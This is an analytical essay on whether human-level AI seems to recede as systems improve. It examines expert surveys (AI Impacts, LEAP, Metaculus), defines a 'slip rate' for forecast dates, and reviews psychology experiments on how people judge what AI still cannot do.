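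Of these checks, the cousin most clearly fails the last. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* comes close to failing it too. It treats a set of failures as strong evidence that current methods won't lead to AGI, but says in advance that a model's success on all the same tasks wouldn't change that view. This can't be right as a general rule. Suppose someone is 60% confident in the view and thinks a model is equally likely to fail or succeed. If a failure would raise their confidence to 80%, a success must lower it to 40%, because the two have to average 60%. A partial defence is that AI companies could fix those particular failures once the tasks were published, so a later success would be weaker evidence. The、paper could meet the check by describing the type of task and letting someone else write new examples that no developer had seen.

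The next table applies the checks to four criteria.

| Criterion | Stated in advance? | Do ordinary humans meet it? | Does it predict anything else? | Is it clear what would satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | Yes | No | Very little | Yes |
| Turing test | Yes | Usually | Less than people expected | Only if the rules are fixed |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Partly | Uncertain | For the test, but not for AGI |
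| Trillions of dollars in revenue | Yes | Not directly | Yes, but price interferes | Roughly |

Serious researchers endorsed chess as a test of human-level AI before machines could play it well. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Dropping the test corrected a mistake, because Deep Blue's victory led to so little else. Those who had endorsed it should have admitted that they had been wrong about chess.

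In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether an interrogator can tell it from a person in a typed conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, interrogators talked to a person and a machine for five minutes and then chose which was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. A critic who now asks for an hour's conversation with expert interrogators may have a good case, since five minutes is too short to expose many deficits. But she should set the length and the pass mark before anyone tests the next model.

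ARC-AGI-3 does well on the first check, and *Summits and Goalposts* praises the whole series for setting each new target before systems can reach it. At the time, the best models scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score with OpenAI's memory features, yet even a later version fell short of Epoch's standard, so good scores on unfamiliar games don't yet seem to predict much about how well a model can do a job. ARC Prize warned early on that saturating the test wouldn't prove AGI, so it can't fairly be accused of changing its verdict, but this also means the test can't settle whether a system is AGI.

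Revenue is the only one of the four that directly concerns paid work, and it is the most informative about the world outside the test. It also sets a standard above the ordinary human level. Patel observes that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so a model that equalled the median worker could earn much less than its abilities seem to warrant. He would do better to use the other half of his definition and measure the share of jobs that AI can do from start to finish. That share wouldn't depend on the price of AI, and he could say now what he would conclude if it reached 95%.

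## What expert forecasts did as systems improved

Patel moved his forecast earlier while still seeing most of the deficits he had seen a year before. One podcaster's forecast is weak evidence about experts in general, but several organisations have asked AI researchers and forecasters the same questions more than once. If progress makes human-level AI seem further away, the dates they forecast should have moved later.

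### The slip rate

A forecaster's predicted date can move later even as the wait she expects gets shorter. Suppose she says in 2020 that human-level AI will arrive in 2050, and in 2024 she changes this to 2052. Her date is two years later, but four years have passed, so the expected wait has fallen from 30 years to 28.

The slip rate is the change in the forecast date divided by the time between the two forecasts. If she gives the date *D*₁ at time *t*₁ and *D*₂ at time *t*₂, it is

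$$s = \frac{D_2 - D_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

Her slip rate is 2/4, or 0.5. The goal is receding only if the rate is above 1, because the expected wait doesn't grow otherwise.

| Slip rate | Forecast date | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Moves earlier | Shrinks by more than a year each year |
| 0 | Stays the same | Shrinks by a year each year |
| Between 0 and 1 | Moves later | Shrinks by less than a year each year |
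| 1 | Moves a year later each year | Stays the same |
| Above 1 | Moves more than a year later each year | Grows |

Some slippage is normal even when nobody learns anything new about AI. If a forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already, her 50% date is always about thirteen and a half years away. The date moves back one year each year, a slip rate of exactly 1, even though she has noticed no new deficits. Most forecasters think the yearly chance rises over time, so their dates slip more slowly. But each year without human-level AI rules out some of the early dates, so a forecaster whose date stays the same must have received some encouraging news.

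A slip rate above 1 can also occur when a forecaster notices no new deficits but pushes her date back because she now expects money or computer chips to run short.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals four times. The main survey question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first two dates in the next table are from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), and the third is from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the fourth.

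| Survey | Year by which HLMI is 50% likely | Expected wait | Slip rate since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years | −0.3 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | −10 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | −4 |

The slip rate was negative every time, so the expected date moved earlier and the goal did not recede. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. In those months, millions of people, including AI researchers, found out that language models invent references and fail at simple puzzles. Seeing these failures may have added to researchers' lists of what was missing, but seeing what the models did well evidently affected their forecasts more.

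AI Impacts surveys different people each time, which could account for some of the change. In 2023 it expanded from two publication venues to six. The next survey used the same six venues, but the forecast date still moved five years earlier. The questions have also stayed almost identical since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The people who reply to these surveys may not be typical. For the latest one, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The sample is probably also biased the other way, because staff at the leading AI companies publish less in these venues than they used to, and Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks these staff are underrepresented.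 To limit such biases, AI Impacts paid respondents and kept the topic out of the invitation. In 2023 it found that most groups it could check had replied at similar rates.

Reporting a single year also hides how uncertain the respondents are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two dates instead. Its analysis of the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A shift of five years is small compared with that 55-year range, but the shift of 19 years since 2016 is harder to dismiss.

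The forecast dates moved earlier three times in a row, which fits poorly with Newman's warning that forecasts are always likely to be too optimistic. A forecaster who knew that her next three revisions would all go in the same direction should already have made part of the change. The successive moves are therefore a sign that researchers were slow to take account of progress, though the later forecasts may turn out to be the wrong ones, and nobody can yet judge how accurate any of the dates are. The latest answers are nearly two years old, so they can't show how researchers reacted to the systems of 2025 and 2026.

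### Why the date for all occupations is 56 years later

The same surveys ask about full automation of labour, when every occupation could be fully automated. In the latest one, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. The two answers are hard to reconcile if taken literally, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though it thinks the different definitions and wording play some part.

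A question about occupations may make people think of more things that AI still lacks. Before AI Impacts asked respondents for a date for all occupations, it asked them about particular ones, including surgeon, and had them name one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will have more obstacles in mind than someone who has read "every task". The psychologists Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found a similar effect in 2004, when people estimated that everyday tasks such as Christmas shopping would take longer if they had first listed the steps.

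In the latest AI Impacts survey, the expected wait is 18 years for one question and 74 years for the question that lists particular jobs. If the list causes the difference, thinking about what AI still can't do lengthens forecasts. Nobody has shown this, but AI Impacts could test it by asking some respondents about all occupations without mentioning any particular job.

Full automation of all occupations is also the only goal in these surveys that moved further away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, put it about 120 years away, or around 2136. By 2022 the date was 2164, a slip rate of nearly 5, while the date for HLMI had moved slightly earlier. The full automation date then fell to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. But dates this remote depend heavily on how the analysts combine the answers. In 2016 the median respondent said 100 years, 20 years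 less than the paper's headline figure, and using that number would make the later slip even larger.

### Asking the same people again

Surveying the same people again avoids the problem of a changing sample. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed researchers who had taken part in the 2016 survey, publishing the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). For the 49 people whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, or 14 years in three, a slip rate of 4.7. In the survey as a whole, forecasts for several near-term milestones moved earlier.

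This is the closest any expert survey comes to Newman's paradox, in which people see the next few steps getting nearer and the goal getting further away, but the evidence is weak. The change for the 49 wasn't statistically significant, and the wider group that Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 gave 2060, about the same as the 2016 respondents. According to AI Impacts, Zhang and colleagues also reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of their data isn't directly comparable with the other surveys.

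A larger group has since answered the same question twice, and its forecasts moved in the opposite direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel, known as LEAP, also includes a sample of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting contests.

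In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

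About 74% of people changed their rating by no more than one point, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than that. The share of experts who thought an impact on the scale of electricity was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The rating is a forecast of impact, so it could rise because people expect companies to adopt AI faster, even if they think human-level AI is no closer. Still, anyone who had concluded that human-level AI was getting further away would have had a reason to lower their rating, and few lowered it by more than a point.

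### LEAP's date for AGI

The same 2026 survey asked about AGI, which LEAP defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

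These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance overall corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional forecast, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts 62.5% at about 2057, halfway between the two dates. That figure is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but quoting 2050 as the experts' 50% date makes them sound more confident than they are.

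The question also asks forecasters to predict what the panel will say, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI will exist. A forecaster might expect a system to meet the definition in 2040 but half the panel to deny it until 2045. Critics raised this problem about an earlier LEAP question in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report to make clear that the figure was a prediction of panellists' opinions. If people tend to find new requirements whenever AI meets the old ones, this form of question will give later dates.

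LEAP has no slip rate for AGI yet, because the 2026 survey was the first to repeat an earlier question, and that question was about impact. But the survey also asked for a forecast that can be checked, METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was most of the way to the median forecast, with more than seven months left.

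The experts' longer forecast also looks cautious. They gave a 50% chance that a system would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings, or roughly one every 20 months if 2030 means the middle of that year. The 80% horizon had grown roughly sevenfold in the approximately five months between METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The experts were judging one benchmark, and as Naam would point out, a person can underestimate progress on it and still be right about AGI. But the experts erred by underestimating progress, which is the opposite of the error Newman expects.

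Other definitions and samples give far earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The middle respondent expected it by about 2031, although about half the sample thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The survey was small and online, so the 20-year difference from LEAP mostly shows how much the definition and the choice of experts matter.

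### Metaculus and weakly general AI

The clearest recent case of a receding date comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. In August 2025, its forecasters' combined date for the arrival of a "weakly general" AI system was April 2027. In July 2026, it was August 2028. The date had moved back 16 months in 11 months, a slip rate of about 1.5, and the expected wait had grown from 20 months to 25.

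The systems improved a great deal in those 11 months, so this looks like the paradox. But the question has its own meaning of weakly general AI, which is a single system that can do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as the top quarter of university applicants on the mathematics part of an American entrance exam, having had fewer than ten such exams in its training data
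- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and visit all 24 rooms, using no more than the equivalent of 100 hours of play

None of these is obviously beyond the systems of 2026, which solve research problems in mathematics and do well on unfamiliar games. The obstacle may be that nobody has a strong reason to run the tests. The exam condition is especially hard to test, because the internet text used to train a language model probably includes more than ten old exams. An AI company could run this test by training a model without them, but it would gain little.

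Forecasters on this question have to guess when someone will demonstrate all four and when Metaculus will accept the result. If they come to think that no company will bother with the demonstration, their date slips even as their estimate of AI's abilities rises. If they see a constant chance each month, the passage of time alone could also produce a slip rate of up to 1. That leaves about five months of slippage, which the question's rules could easily explain.

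### How far researchers think they have come

All these forecasts combine distance and pace. A few surveys asked about distance more directly. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson guessed that in the field he knew best, AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in the previous 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. He then put the same question to about 15 AI experts, each for their own subfield.

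If a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years and keeps going at the same average speed, the time left is

$$\frac{T}{f} - T$$

This calculation gives between 180 and 380 years for Hanson's own guess. For his experts, AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports a median of 372 years from 2020.

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts similarly asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. Their answers implied far shorter waits, again counted from 2020, than those in Hanson's survey, but the waits varied with the researchers' experience.

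| Respondents | Number | Median implied wait |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years |
| At least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 years |
| Less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |
| Narrow subfields, such as robotics | 70 | 44 years |
| Machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 years |
| All | 107 | 36 years |

(The counts for narrow subfields and machine learning as a whole add up to 139, although AI Impacts used only 107 responses, so the comparison between those two rows may contain an error.)

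The obvious explanation is that people who know a field well see more of what it still lacks. Those who have spent 20 years on machine vision know how many cases it still fails on, while newcomers have seen mainly the latest successes. The forecasts for machine learning as a whole also fit this explanation. They implied an earlier date for reaching human level than the forecasts for narrow subfields did, even though the whole field can hardly get there before its subfields. Thinking about robotics in particular may bring to mind more of what robots can't do.

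Veterans and newcomers can give different forecasts even if they agree about what is still missing. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI between 1996 and 2011, and another 10% by 2016. A researcher who joined in 1996 has seen it cover 15% in 20 years. At that average speed, the remaining 85% will take about 113 years. Her colleague who joined in 2011 has seen it cover 10% in five years, which puts the remaining 85% at 42.5 years. Their estimates differ because her average includes the slow years before he joined.

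AI Impacts found that 67% of respondents to the 2016 survey said they had seen more progress in the second half of their time in their field than in the first. It offers this speedup as one possible explanation for why veterans' answers implied longer waits than newcomers' did. Another is that newcomers may overrate recent progress.

The calculation may exaggerate the difference. People unsure how far a field has come may pick a modest-sounding fraction regardless of how long they have been watching. Someone with five years in the field who says 15% implies a wait of 24 years from 2020, while someone with 20 years who says 12% implies a wait of about 143 years. These are almost exactly the two groups' medians, although the fractions hardly differ. If all the researchers had estimated progress since the same year, it would be much easier to tell whether veterans thought human-level AI was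 further away.

The most experienced group had only eight people, too few for the survey to settle the matter. Later surveys gave dates near the 2044 implied by the newcomers' answers, far from the veterans' 2162. The method also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If every subfield must reach that level, the date depends on the slowest one, and all these estimated waits are too short.

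### Familiarity with the newest systems

People with close experience of the latest systems, which is different from long experience of the field, tend to expect human-level AI sooner. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic staff and American adults for *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

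AI company staff work with AI systems every day and must see more failures than almost anyone, but they also see more successes. Among staff, 59% said that a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. However, people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company, and many of them own a share of it. Comparing their forecasts with other people's therefore can't show that using the systems shortened anybody's forecast, though it does make it hard to argue that close familiarity usually lengthens forecasts.

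Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar divide among the 25 leading researchers they interviewed in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that AI would set off explosive growth. The company researchers may know of unpublished results, or academics may be freer to doubt.

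Experts can also acknowledge deficits and still expect rapid progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that today's systems "still have many weaknesses", but reports tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. In his forecast in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists AI's remaining limitations as confusion, too little initiative, a lack of awareness of its situation and a tendency to make things up. He thinks these are shrinking about as fast as METR's time horizons are growing, and gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034.

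Alexander also allows for deficits he can't see. One of his reasons for expecting a later date is that AI might be unsuited to jobs in some way that its other limitations currently hide, which is close to Newman's point about the film audience. Alexander includes this possibility in the later part of his forecast, which reaches 75% only in 2045.

### Adding up the gaps

Another way to turn deficits into a date is to estimate how long each one will take to fix and add up the times. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and others used this "benchmarks and gaps" method in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. They were forecasting something well short of human-level AI, a "superhuman coder" that can do all the programming in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers.

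One group of forecasters first estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research-engineering tasks that take people about a day. They then listed what a system with a top score might still be unable to do. It might fail on longer projects, in large and complicated programs, or when nobody had supplied a quick way to check the work. It might be unable to handle several connected projects at once, or lack the specialised skills used at an AI company. It might also be too slow or expensive. They estimated a range of times for closing each gap, and added one more item for gaps they hadn't thought of.

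In simplified form, if the benchmark saturates at time *t*₀, the listed gaps take *g*₁ to *g*ₙ to close at the present pace, the allowance for unlisted gaps is *u*, and AI itself makes research *a* times faster along the way, the forecast is

$$t_0 + \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n + u}{a}$$

Suppose the listed gaps add up to 24 months, the allowance is six months and *a* is 1.5. The superhuman coder then arrives 20 months after AI systems beat the benchmark. If somebody discovers a new gap that will take three months to close, a forecaster can move three months from the allowance to the list without changing the date. She should forecast a later date only when discoveries use up the allowance or convince her that it was too small. The bookkeeper's employer had no allowance, so every discovery made the job look longer.

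The sum is only as reliable as the estimates it adds together, and nobody has data on how long most such gaps take to close. The allowance is the hardest to estimate because it covers whatever the forecasters have overlooked. Adding the times also assumes that developers close one gap after another. If they worked on all of them at once, the gap that took longest to close would matter more than the total. A single advance might also close several gaps.

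The best-known criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal and also helped expose the problem with LEAP's wording. He mainly criticized the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon would probably take less time than the last, arguing that it had little support in the data and largely determined the model's predicted date for the superhuman coder. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected mistakes in the model.

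In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the method with a new model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the April version had. If we treat the two as forecasts of the same event, the slip rate is about 4. The date moved mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding, which means a lower *a* in the formula. The list of gaps contributed little to the change.

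In November 2026, Kokotajlo returned to his forecast of 2027. This fits the same pattern, because METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled is also evidence about *a*. A forecaster who doubles *a* halves the time she allows for every remaining gap, including gaps she hasn't yet discovered.

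## How the public judges what AI still cannot do

Most people outside the field judge AI from the news, chatbots' answers and what they know of their own jobs, rather than by listing its remaining gaps and estimating how long each will take to close. Psychologists have run experiments on several parts of this judgment. The experiments below can suggest why someone's estimate of the distance might change, but the psychologists didn't ask participants when human-level AI would arrive. The evidence on dates comes from surveys.

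### How news about AI changes people's idea of a human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin's *The AI Effect* (2023) reports four experiments with nearly 5,000 people, which the two also describe in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They sorted human traits into those AI seems to share, such as logic, memory and language, and those it seems to lack, such as humour, personality and beliefs. They ran a survey to check that other people agreed. Some participants then read an article about advances in AI, while others read about an unrelated topic, such as trees, or read nothing. Everyone rated how essential the traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the traits it seems to lack as more essential than the other participants did.

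The result has the same name as the old thesis that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. But here, participants gave more weight to other traits without lowering their ratings of logic, memory or language, which they still considered part of being human.

If people come to see an ability AI lacks as more essential to being human, AI could look less human to them even if it hadn't changed. Suppose a woman rates language and humour as equally essential, at 5 out of 7, and thinks AI has only language. By her ratings, AI has half of what is essential. If an article leads her to raise humour to 6, AI's share falls to five elevenths, or about 45%.

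Her timeline might not get longer, though. The experiments measured what people think is essential to humans. The same article might persuade her that AI is advancing quickly and will reach human level sooner. Beliefs and personality aren't tasks, so she could think AI will never have them and still expect it to do every job. Santoro and Monin ran the experiments before ChatGPT came out, and they wonder whether people who routinely use such tools would react the same way.

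### Machines that make people seem less human

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) found that AI can also lower people's opinion of humans. In one of their experiments, 280 people read an article about AI. One version ended by claiming that AI had become astonishingly good at understanding and responding to emotions, and the other said that it was still poor at this. Participants then rated AI and a typical stranger on a scale from 0, for an object with no intelligence, to 100, for a mature human.

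| Average position on the scale | AI poor with emotions | AI good with emotions |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 27 | 41 |
| A typical person | 83 | 78 |
| Gap | 57 | 37 |

The gap shrank by 20 points, and more than a quarter of the change came from lower ratings of people. Participants could also enter a draw for a gift card, and they read about harsh working conditions at Amazon's warehouses before choosing one. Among those who had read that AI was good with emotions, 65% chose Amazon's card, compared with 52% of the others.

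Kim and McGill found that a robot that seemed to have feelings lowered people's view of humans, but that the effect reversed when the robot also had abilities that no human has. They showed 451 people a video of a two-legged robot either dancing, which makes it seem to have feelings, or doing parkour. When the robot's other abilities were ordinary, people who saw it dance dehumanised humans more, averaging 3.32 on a seven-point scale, against 2.99 for those who saw parkour. When the description also gave the robot infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision, people who saw it dance dehumanised humans less, averaging 2.83 against 3.16. Their explanation is that people's view of humans moves towards a machine that seems similar to them and away from one that is plainly different.

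In an experiment with 651 people, a description of an AI therapist that responds to subtle emotions lowered participants' opinion of humans, but a description of an AI that showed only intelligence, by making intricate medical diagnoses, had no significant effect.

These experiments did test beliefs about AI, but the differences were small, and participants rated whether people in general are cold, superficial or lacking in self-restraint. Someone who thinks people have these faults may not think they are less capable. If she did, human-level AI might seem closer, the opposite of what the trait ratings suggest. The two sets of results are compatible, because Santoro and Monin's participants could still see personality and feelings as things AI lacks, while some of Kim and McGill's participants had just read that AI was acquiring them.

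### What people infer from a machine's answers

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied people's beliefs about language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people how a model had done on one question and asked whether it would get another right. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks and found that people generalise from one answer to another in consistent ways, but that language models often don't succeed or fail where people expect. When mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can even do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it.

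Suppose a weak model's obvious failures make a user cautious, so she asks it only ten questions, and it answers nine correctly. A stronger model impresses her, so she asks it 50, and it answers 40 correctly. She has now seen ten mistakes instead of one, and the success rate has dropped from 90% to 80%, even though the stronger model would have answered all of the original ten correctly. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to explaining how people could notice more deficits as systems improve. But it concerns what models can do now, and a user who trusts a model with harder questions may still expect the next model to fix the current one's mistakes.

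People may also judge a mistake more harshly when a machine makes it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five experiments in which participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human to forecast outcomes such as how well business students had done. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. Many participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes.

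This is only an analogy for human-level AI, because the model was a simple formula and the participants were choosing whom to rely on that day. Their belief about learning could still matter, because someone who thinks a machine can't learn from an error will treat each error as a lasting deficit. She would be partly right about a language model, which doesn't learn from its work as a person does, but its developers may fix the fault in the next version.

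People may also become stricter without noticing. David Levari and colleagues reported seven experiments in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018). In the basic version, people looked at hundreds of dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue or purple. As the researchers showed fewer blue dots, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them or paid them to be consistent. People did something similar when they judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

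The equivalent for AI would be a manager who checks 100 letters a week that an AI system has drafted. At first, 50 contain a factual error, and she rejects those. A year later only six do, but she also rejects 24 for clumsy phrasing she would once have accepted. Rejections have fallen by 40%, while factual errors have fallen by 88%. Her standard has risen, though she had no wish to deny the system credit. Nobody seems to have tested whether people judge AI this way. Levari and colleagues also found the reverse, that people's idea of blue narrowed when blue dots became more common. A manager who sees more errors because she has given the system harder work might therefore become more lenient.

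### The public's forecast for longer software tasks

In LEAP's 2026 survey, the public expected much slower progress than experts and superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

The three groups agreed much more closely about the near future. The next table shows each group's forecast for the end of 2026 and the implied doubling time from then until the horizon reaches eight hours, assuming it does so in the middle of the forecast year.

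| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Reaches eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.4 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2.8 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.3 years |

The public therefore expected the horizon to double from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months, then take more than seven years to double again. The common tendency to underestimate exponential growth can't fully explain this, because even if the horizon grew by the same number of hours every year, at the pace the public expected for the rest of 2026, it would reach eight hours in 2029.

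The table combines medians from separate questions, so perhaps no single person held both views. Some members of the public may also have found a question about an 80% horizon hard to interpret, and given a date that sounded far enough away. Either way, the public and the experts differ mostly about what happens after 2026, which does not suggest that the public had noticed deficits the experts had missed.

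The public's average rating of AI's impact on society by 2040 rose slightly in nine months, from 7.18 to 7.25, less than the experts' or the superforecasters' ratings did. It might have fallen if AI's new failings had made human-level AI seem further away.

### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the future

Sacher and colleagues' survey of 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults shows a similar pattern. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the adults in August 2026. The researchers asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anybody used it for that. The tasks ranged from a routine email to a Nobel-level discovery.

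The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each thought current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study. But 90% of staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the adults. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the adults said AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

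If the groups see roughly the same deficits today, their forecasts must differ mainly because they expect different rates of progress, or because many of the adults think some deficits are permanent. But the agreement might be partly accidental. Someone who has never used AI for research could guess that it can run a study, and someone at Anthropic could give the same answer after watching it do most of one.

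The adults' answers should also be interpreted cautiously. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, explains that they came from an opt-in online panel, which Morning Consult weighted to match the US population. Between 12% and 21% answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues excluded those responses. The 39% of adults who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 were therefore about 31% to 34% of everyone asked.

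Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose to 44%. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between the two surveys, which might explain the rise, but two surveys a month apart are too few to establish a trend.

### Whether people see deficits best in their own work

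US workers expected much less of AI in their own jobs. Only 5% thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with over half of Anthropic's staff. This may be because people know their own jobs in detail, and so can think of many things AI couldn't do there, but know little about Nobel-level science.

The two questions set very different standards, though. A Nobel-level discovery is a single achievement, while doing 80% of someone's work means doing most of a long list of tasks, which may include physical ones like lifting patients or mending a roof. Since AI's abilities are so uneven, a nurse could reasonably expect AI to make a great discovery in chemistry before it can do most of her work.

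Comparing workers with different amounts of experience is more informative. The New Indian Express article *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year* describes another Anthropic survey, of about 9,700 people who use its Claude models. Those with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year did. This fits the idea that people who know a job better see more of what a machine would get wrong, as some AI researchers with long careers seemed to in 2016.

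But experienced workers have different duties from beginners. A senior lawyer may spend her day negotiating and calming clients, while a junior one summarises documents. If AI is better at summaries, they can give different answers and both be right about their own work. Pride may also have influenced the answers, because respondents worried more about junior colleagues losing their jobs than about losing their own.

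The more experienced workers did not expect slower progress. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that expectations about the pace were "strikingly consistent" across levels of experience, places and professions. (The headline goes too far, since in the article's breakdown about half of users said AI could handle at least 30% of their tasks.) So even if experience helps people notice AI's deficits in their own work, it doesn't seem to make them expect AI to overcome those deficits more slowly.

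The existing surveys show who reports more deficits in AI, but not whose reports are most accurate. A better test would ask experienced workers, beginners and outsiders which tasks on the same list an AI system would fail, then give the system those tasks. If the experienced workers predicted its failures most accurately, that would show that they see deficits best.

### Other reasons for the gap with Anthropic's staff

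One explanation for the public's lower expectations is that many people have hardly used AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, polled 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 and found that 44% had used AI tools minimally or not at all. In Anthropic's comparison with its staff, 56% of the Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, but only 28% of those who had never tried it did. Regular users presumably see more of AI's mistakes, so they would probably be the more pessimistic group if seeing a machine fail lowered people's forecasts as strongly as it lowered trust in Dietvorst's experiments. However, optimists may also be more inclined to use AI.

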